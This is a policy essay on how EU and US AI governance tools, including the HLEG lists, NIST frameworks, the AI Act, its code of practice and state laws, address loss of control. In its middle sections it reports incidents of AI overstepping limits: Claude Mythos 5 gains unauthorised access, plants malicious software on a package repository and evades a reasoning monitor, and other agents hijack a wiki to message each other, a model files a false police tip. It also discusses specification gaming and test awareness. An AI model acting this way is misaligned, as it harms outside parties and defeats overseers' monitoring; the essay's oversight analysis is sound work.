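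The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group presented its revised Assessment List, a self-assessment, on 17 July 2020. *European Commission's High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List* names developers, data scientists, legal officers, managers and procurement officers among the intended users. Inside Global Tech (2020), a law firm's blog, noted that the list was voluntary, that organisations could add or ignore elements, and that no certification scheme existed.

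The two versions differ in what the group asked about control:

| Subject | Pilot version, 2019 | Revised list, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Who is the "human in control", and when and how can that person intervene? | Have the people who oversee the system had "specific training on how to exercise oversight"? |
| Stopping a system | Is there "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation where needed"? Does it stop everything, stop part of the process, or hand control to a person? | Is there a "stop button" or a procedure "to safely abort an operation when needed"? |
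| Self-learning systems | Are there "more specific mechanisms of control and oversight"? | Are there "specific oversight and control measures" for the system's self-learning or autonomous nature? |
| Unintended solutions | None | Did you consider harm from a system "learning novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function"? |

The last question is the closest to AI safety research. An objective function is the score that a system learns to raise, so the question is about specification gaming. The expert group had cut its warning about self-improving AI fifteen months earlier, so this safety concern entered a trustworthy AI tool after the vocabulary was well established. But the group asked the question only of organisations whose systems keep learning in use. A company whose language model finished training before release could skip it, although models also learn to game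 their objectives during training.

A "yes" to any of these questions proves little. A company may have a stop button that nobody has ever pressed, and the group did not ask how quickly it works. The group also asked whether organisations had defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use, but it let them choose the metrics and levels for their own products.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

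NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system gives valid and reliable results, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, and protects privacy. People can also understand how it reaches its results, someone answers for it and is open about it, and its developers keep harmful bias in check so that it treats people fairly. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays would make someone responsible for it (Govern), work out which patients it might fail (Map), test its error rates on those patients (Measure), and decide whether to restrict or withdraw it (Manage).

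In a passage on setting priorities, NIST wrote that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This is much firmer than the EU group's request for regular assessments, because NIST told developers what to do. But NIST left each organisation to choose how much risk to tolerate and supplied no test for deciding whether a catastrophic risk is present, so a developer who has never looked for one has no reason to stop.

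NIST advised organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, and warned that failing to measure a risk does not show that it is low. It also named response times to failures as one possible safety metric and, like the US order of December 2020, asked for ways to deactivate a system that strays from its intended use. An organisation could combine these by testing how quickly it can shut a system down, though the test would only work for a system that does not resist shutdown.

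In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with about 200 suggested actions and a list of twelve risks:

- False or harmful content: confabulation (confident false statements), violent or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, and damage to the integrity of public information
- Weapons and attacks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and weaknesses in information security
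- Rights and resources: privacy, bias, intellectual property, and environmental impacts
- The way people build and use the systems: "human-AI configuration", which includes relying on a system too much, and the supply chain of components

NIST's list of risks does not include loss of control. NIST explained that it had included only risks with existing evidence and had not considered speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It did not apply this rule very strictly, since it kept biological weapons on the list while reporting research in which language models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine.

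NIST's April 2024 draft included misaligned or badly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in its definition of "human-AI configuration". The July version covers over-reliance, emotional attachment and treating the system as a person, but omits both of the earlier items. The deletion resembles the one in the EU guidelines, though it is much smaller. It came two months after ministers in Seoul listed deception among the ways a model might evade human oversight.

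### Properties with a number

Standards bodies have done the most to turn the listed properties into measures. ISO and its partner IEC have published documents on measuring classifier performance, on bias, and on the robustness of neural networks. NIST has issued guidance on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a system reveals about any one person. Invented figures for a program that sorts 1,000 job applications can illustrate all four.

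Suppose the program judges 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. It shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a gap of 9 percentage points and a ratio of 0.7. Since 1978, US employment regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, as a rule of thumb. A tester then adds hidden text, up to a fixed length, to the applications, and accuracy falls to 60%. That lower figure measures how well the program withstands this one kind of attack.

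For privacy, let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If ε is 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. If ε is 5, the factor can be as high as 148, so the guarantee is much weaker.

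The standards mostly explain how to calculate these numbers and leave others to decide which values are acceptable. Measures of fairness can also conflict. If the share of qualified applicants differs between men and women, an imperfect program generally can't give both groups equally reliable predictions and also equal error rates, so someone has to choose between them. Critics can still recalculate the figures and dispute that choice.

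In 2024 ISO and IEC also published a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, which covers how an operator observes a system's state and takes over from it. The specification is useful for engineering, but it does not give buyers a general score for comparing two systems.

| Property | What the tools and standards offer | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error rates on test data | Numerical |
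| Fairness between groups | Gaps and ratios in outcomes or errors | Numerical |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy on altered inputs | Numerical |
| Privacy loss | The bound ε | Numerical |
| Human oversight | Whether someone has the task and the training | Yes or no |
| Stopping a system | Whether a procedure exists; NIST also suggests response times | Mostly yes or no |
| Unintended ways to score well | Whether the developer considered them, for systems that learn in use | Yes or no |
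| Resistance to correction or shutdown | Nothing specific | None |
| Copying itself without permission | Nothing specific | None |
| Goals that change from one system to its successor | Nothing specific | None |

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

One case shows how the tools would apply to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The police first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81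 days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of unintended action, including cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and describes the impact of all of them as minimal. The form submissions were a very mild failure of control. The model did roughly what its instructions called for, and the decision to let it use live websites was at least as much to blame as its behaviour. But it affected people outside the company in a way nobody at the company had intended, and for weeks none of those people knew.

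| Tool | Most relevant item | Stage | Would it have flagged the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU pilot list, 2019 | Who is in control, and when can that person intervene? | Design | Yes, if nobody had to approve a form before the model sent it |
| EU revised list, 2020 | Ways to detect and respond to adverse effects on users and other affected people | Design | Probably, unless the developer pointed to its general monitoring |
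| NIST framework, Map | Who might the system affect? | Before use | Yes, since nobody could answer this for random web pages |
| NIST framework, Manage | Tell affected people about incidents | After the event | Only once someone had found the incident, and with no deadline |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Information integrity | Before use | Doubtful, since the main concern is false content that spreads in public |
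| Technical standards | Accuracy and robustness | Testing | No |

The older, vaguer questions are the most useful here. An honest answer to the pilot question about who can intervene would have exposed the weakness before the exercise began. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody was watching when it needed to be pressed. The completed form might even have passed an accuracy test.

All the tools were easier to apply to a product with a known purpose, such as hiring software, than to an exercise inside an AI company. The expert group and NIST expected users to start from a system's intended use and work out who it might harm. Anthropic's exercise had no fixed use, because the model chose its own tasks. A short question about whether the system can send anything to outsiders without human approval would have been more useful than most of the existing items.

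### How companies test for dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Specialists now test for many things the checklists leave out. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the tester hides a piece of data in a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the tester may have given it poor instructions or tools, or the model may have performed below its ability.

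Testing for loss of control is harder because the tester must find out what a model would do without being asked, and whether people would notice in time. A capability test sometimes reveals this by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a cyber exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

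Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. Rare failures are harder to measure. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the tester can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 7% after 43 runs. To show that a model fails less than once in a million runs, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure, all of them resembling real use.

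That last condition is the hardest to satisfy. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

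Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. In a replication it has since built, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so this apparent progress doesn't show how often they would take such an action on the real internet.

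Monitoring has a similar weakness. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated and the monitor reached the same conclusion. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour. Finding past incidents is also laborious. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident, and its second covered roughly 481 million.

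### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Companies combine such tests into an argument about overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. It concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

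METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They had less faith in the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

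This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. If a model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe, the next model needs a new assessment, and at some point the argument will have to depend on safeguards such as monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

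The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions. METR got much better access for a later study of how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

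AI that does AI research is close to the system described in the EU expert group's deleted warning, one that builds its own successors, but measures of it are still crude. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

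In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but a model may have learned in training only to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. As an evaluator, Cotra has a professional interest in more evaluation, but the incidents at Anthropic support the same conclusion.

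### Why control was left without a measure

The successful measures are older than the policy vocabulary. Computer scientists defined differential privacy in 2006 and were measuring how small changes to an image fool a neural network by 2013. Policymakers collected measures that already existed, but had no comparable set for loss of control. This makes it harder to argue that the vocabulary steered measurement away from control, although NIST did organise much of its Measure function around its seven characteristics, and a property outside that list gets no heading and is easy to forget.

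The other explanation, that loss of control was not measurable before capable general models existed, is mostly right about the systems that matter, but researchers had made a start. In 2017 a DeepMind team published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of very simple computer games for testing learning systems. In one, a system could press a button to disable its own off-switch. In another, it could cheat when no supervisor was present. The researchers gave each system a visible reward and kept a hidden score for whether it behaved as they wanted. The two standard systems they tested did badly on the hidden score. Good results in a small game would be weak evidence of how a general agent would behave, but the expert group could have pointed to this work when it asked for research.

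A lack of measures also can't explain the missing questions, because the 2020 list asked about effects on society at large and on democracy, which nobody had measures for either. Nor did the group's vocabulary prevent it from asking whether a system might learn to avoid being switched off, since that question would have fitted under human oversight. More likely reasons are the members' long quarrel over whether general AI was realistic and the fact that few organisations filling in the list in 2020 had a system to which the question would apply.

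By 2024 there was much less excuse for leaving loss of control out of a risk framework. Outside evaluators had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. NIST's Generative AI Profile treated the risks of more advanced systems as speculative, yet it listed biological weapons as a risk despite thin evidence. NIST may have expected its new AI Safety Institute to deal with control, but a company that followed only the profile would not have learned that it should test for such abilities.

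The strongest evidence for the second explanation is the current state of testing. Specialists in misalignment and control now have capable models to study, and they still can't measure the risk reliably. Different wording in the 2019 guidelines would not have given the EU a reliable test by 2020. Much of the recent progress has come from studying how models behave. Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and argues that developers can measure such failures once they have a concrete example. In 2019 there were no widely used general-purpose agents to provide such examples. Asking about control earlier might have brought the research forward, and it would at least have required organisations to record that they had no answer.

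## How EU and US law treat loss of control and catastrophic risk

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rule aimed at AI that escapes human control. By October 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments, and it could fine companies that failed in their duties. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, two of which take effect in January 2027.

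### The trust words in the AI Act

Recital 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives one purpose of the law as promoting "the uptake of human centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 repeats this almost word for word. Recitals are opening paragraphs that explain a law and help courts interpret its articles, but they create no duties. Other recitals state that the EU should lead in the uptake of trustworthy AI, that AI should be human-centric "as a prerequisite", and that rules for high-risk systems should take the expert group's 2019 guidelines into account.

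In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament asked that people be able to regain control over AI at any time. Recital 8 of the AI Act cites the resolution only as a request to protect "ethical principles", treating the request about control as part of ethics.

The trust words themselves bind nobody. The Act has no definition of "trustworthy", and no authority can fine a company simply because its AI is untrustworthy. The binding rules are in the articles on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. Most of the seven requirements of 2019 have a counterpart there:

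| Requirement of 2019 | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable data, with known origins (Article 10) |
| Transparency | Instructions for the organisations that use the system (Article 13) |
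| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10); for some users, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None, only voluntary codes (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Documentation, logs and quality management (Articles 11, 12 and 17) |

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing loss of control. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. This legal duty began as a question in the expert group's checklists. Article 5 bans certain uses, including some kinds of citizen scoring and face recognition, and so restores some of the "red lines" the group had abandoned. The bans have applied since February 2025.

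### Why the proposal left out general-purpose models

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product law. Under that law, a lift manufacturer states what the lift is for, checks the risks of that use, and attaches the CE mark to declare that the lift meets EU rules. The Commission applied the same steps to AI and drew up a list of uses that would count as high-risk.

Under these rules, a company that released a language model for writing any kind of text would have had no high-risk duties, because no use on the list described the model. If a second company had built hiring software on the model, it would have had to vouch for that software without knowing how the first company had trained the model. Loss of control fits this scheme even less well, because the danger depends on what a model can do and can arise before anyone sells the model for any purpose.

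Legislators acknowledged part of the problem in recital 12 of the final AI Act, where they note that the "objectives of the AI system may be different from the intended purpose". But the duties for high-risk systems still start from the intended purpose.

The AI Act covers general-purpose models because the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament proposed adding them, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes. Governments had begun discussing such systems in late 2021, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question urgent. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. The negotiators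 reached a deal on 9 December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

A model falls into this second group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the articles quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). A common estimate for a language model is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts in training) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trains on. With 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, C is about 1.2 × 10^25, just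 over the threshold. The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. It is easy to check, but it measures the computing used in training rather than danger, and a developer who finds a more efficient method can reach the same capabilities while staying below it.

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts models by how general they are, so it may miss a dangerous model that is too specialised. The Commission's 2021 scheme had the opposite problem with very general models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. The usual precaution would be to restrict who can use it. But ESM3 seems to fall outside the Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, partly because the Commission's guidelines interpret "general-purpose" narrowly.

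### What the recitals say about control

The articles on systemic risk do not mention loss of control, but *Recital 110* (available in full on the European Commission's website) refers to it. The recital says that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful bias, disinformation, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

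The phrase about control is identical to one in the Bletchley Declaration, so negotiators evidently took it from a summit on AI safety, not from the expert group's guidelines or the Commission's writing on trust. The reference to models that train other models restores part of the warning that the expert group had deleted in 2019, but not its explanation of what could go wrong.

Recital 110's warning about loss of control is not legally binding. A company could argue that loss of control is not among the systemic risks it has to assess, since the binding definition refers only to broad effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The recital still makes that argument hard to win. The Commission's July 2025 press release, as quoted by ASIS International, also gave "loss of control over the model" as an example of the risks that providers must assess and mitigate.

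### The code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They begin with the Act's aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Companies don't have to sign the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but the company may choose another way to do so.

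According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models".

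This definition is broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led. The report's definition covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the code does not require the loss to be permanent. If a model ignores five in every 100 shutdown commands, its operators can probably still stop it by trying again, but they can no longer do so reliably. Companies can test for small failures like this one, but nobody wants to cause an irreversible loss of control in a test.

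In outline, a signatory has to do the following:

1. Write a safety and security framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. Identify the risks of a particular model, always including the four specified ones.
3. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. Compare the result with its own limits, and if the risk is too high, add safeguards and assess the model again.
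5. Send the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model before putting it on the market.
6. Report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.

If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to an outside computer, the code treats this as a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. Neither the expert group nor NIST had set a deadline for events of this kind.

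Step 4 is the weakest because the company chooses its own limits. Two developers could both follow the procedure even if one accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe loss of control and the other accepts only 1 in 100,000. *Global AI Governance Overview* also says that companies get too little guidance on turning requirements such as measurable risk tiers into effective risk management.

The two vocabularies also came into open conflict during the drafting. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension over whether systemic risk should mean mainly the extreme dangers associated with AI safety or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. Under the resulting compromise, companies should consider risks to rights as one of five broad types, but the four specified risks include almost nothing on rights, except to some extent under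 manipulation. A company must always test whether a model might escape control, but has more discretion over whether to examine it for discrimination. Safety concerns come close to displacing rights here, whereas critics of trustworthy AI describe displacement in the opposite direction.

### What the EU has enforced

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

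The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

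OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The same summer, Anthropic reported unauthorised access to outside organisations during its cyber exercises. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Its questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

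Officials now use the language of AI safety for this work. The European Commission says on its page about the scientific panel that advises the AI Office that it convened a special meeting on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models" and recursive self-improvement. The panel's 60 members include Bengio and Charlotte Stix, who had traced the history of the term "trustworthy AI". Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

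The Commission has not yet fined anyone over these incidents. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

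The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. Some lawyers disagree, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the exemption covered all laboratory work. The dispute matters more for loss of control than for most other risks, because a capable model may be most dangerous before its developer has finished testing it.

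Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, which raises a similar question of timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German website in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when it received it.

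### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

A company that applies the code stops adding safeguards once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) had already objected to this reasoning in the Commission's 2021 proposal, arguing that the Commission equated trustworthiness with acceptability of risk.

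In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission sought to ban AI with "unacceptable" risks and allow high-risk systems if the remaining risks were "acceptable". It described the check before sale as a way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". This wording implies that a system would count as trustworthy once someone had judged its risks acceptable. For many high-risk systems, the developer would make that judgment despite having an interest in selling the system.

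Laux and colleagues add that an institution has to keep earning trust through controls, communication and accountability, because nobody can settle trustworthiness once and for all before a product goes on sale. They studied AI in public bodies, where people often cannot refuse to deal with the system. They mention Dutch software that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. Even if an engineer found its error rate acceptable, residents had good reason not to trust the office that used it.

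*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* supports a good reply to the objection that the Act equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they need a substitute for their own judgment. Under the Act, that substitute is a risk assessment. The CE mark shows that the provider has made one, and regulators oversee the process. On this view, the Act uses acceptable risk as a practical sign of trustworthiness. Legislators also have to decide at some point whether a company may sell a product, and that decision requires a threshold.

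The final EU AI Act addresses some of the criticism of the draft. Providers must keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and people can complain to an authority and, for some decisions, demand an explanation. But developers still make many of the initial judgments about risk.

The reply is most convincing when a third party can check the assessment, as an auditor can for hiring software. Loss of control has no settled test, and the developer both holds most of the evidence and decides how much risk to accept. The criticism by Laux and colleagues, which they made with welfare offices in mind, therefore applies even more strongly to the most advanced models.

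### Catastrophic risk in US state law

American states took a more direct approach. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a legal definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

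- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's statute includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk, whereas in the EU it appears in a recital and a voluntary code. California also sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm, which the EU does not. It sets none for the probability, so a company still has to judge when a risk is "material". The harm threshold is very high, and none of the known incidents of 2026 came close to it.

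California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. The rule does not apply when the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's rules therefore expressly cover unreleased models, while lawyers still dispute how far the EU's rules apply to them.

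New York's legislature originally used the term "critical harm" in its RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. RAISE stands for "Responsible AI Safety and Education", so the drafters saw no conflict between "responsible" and "safety". The Illinois law, SB 315, resembles the other two but goes further on outside checks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

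| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Distinctive duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

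The audits could make the biggest difference, because a company that publishes a framework in California may be the only one that knows whether it complies. The penalties are small compared with the EU's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, while an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that Virkkunen has said the United States is reaching the same protections as Europe through courts and state law. This is only partly true of these three laws. They resemble the EU's rules on systemic risk, but they have no counterpart to its duties for hiring or welfare software and apply mainly to a few very large developers.

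### The duties that the EU postponed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, with effect from 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the dates for the duties on systemic risk.

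| Rules | Nearest vocabulary | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as some citizen scoring | Rights and trustworthy AI | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | Safety and security | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | Trustworthy AI | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Trustworthy AI | December 2027 |
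| High-risk AI in regulated products | Product safety | August 2028 |

For at least another year, the Commission will therefore be able to fine a company for failing to assess whether its model might escape control, while no authority will be able to enforce the Act's rules on human oversight or biased data in hiring software. The duties that follow the 2019 guidelines most closely are the ones that do not yet apply. In the meantime, other laws on discrimination and data protection give people some protection, as do the Act's existing bans on some of the worst abuses.

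The delay is weak evidence that the EU now cares more about catastrophe than about rights. The stated reasons were practical, as technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The rules on general-purpose models needed neither these standards nor national authorities. Experts wrote the code in less than a year, and a single office in Brussels supervises a small number of companies.

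### How loss of control entered the law

The EU AI Act introduced loss of control into EU law while keeping the terms "trustworthy" and "human-centric". The wording on loss of control came from the Bletchley Declaration and appears in a separate chapter of the Act. Companies must assess this risk by what a model can do rather than by the purpose they sell it for.

The Commission had proposed the Act to increase trust in AI, so governments already had a bill to amend when they became alarmed in 2023. American officials had no such bill and used an executive order, which lasted 15 months. The unfinished law on trustworthy AI arguably helped Europeans who wanted binding rules on loss of control.

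The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left out loss of control and catastrophic risk for a different reason: it followed product law, whose sense of "safety" did not cover them. The proposal would probably have had the same gap even if the Commission had called it a law on safe AI.

California provides the clearest example of a law on loss of control being opposed on the grounds that AI should be regulated by use. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because the bill did not take into account whether an AI system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which includes evasion of control in its definition of catastrophic risk but does not require developers to be able to shut a model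 down.
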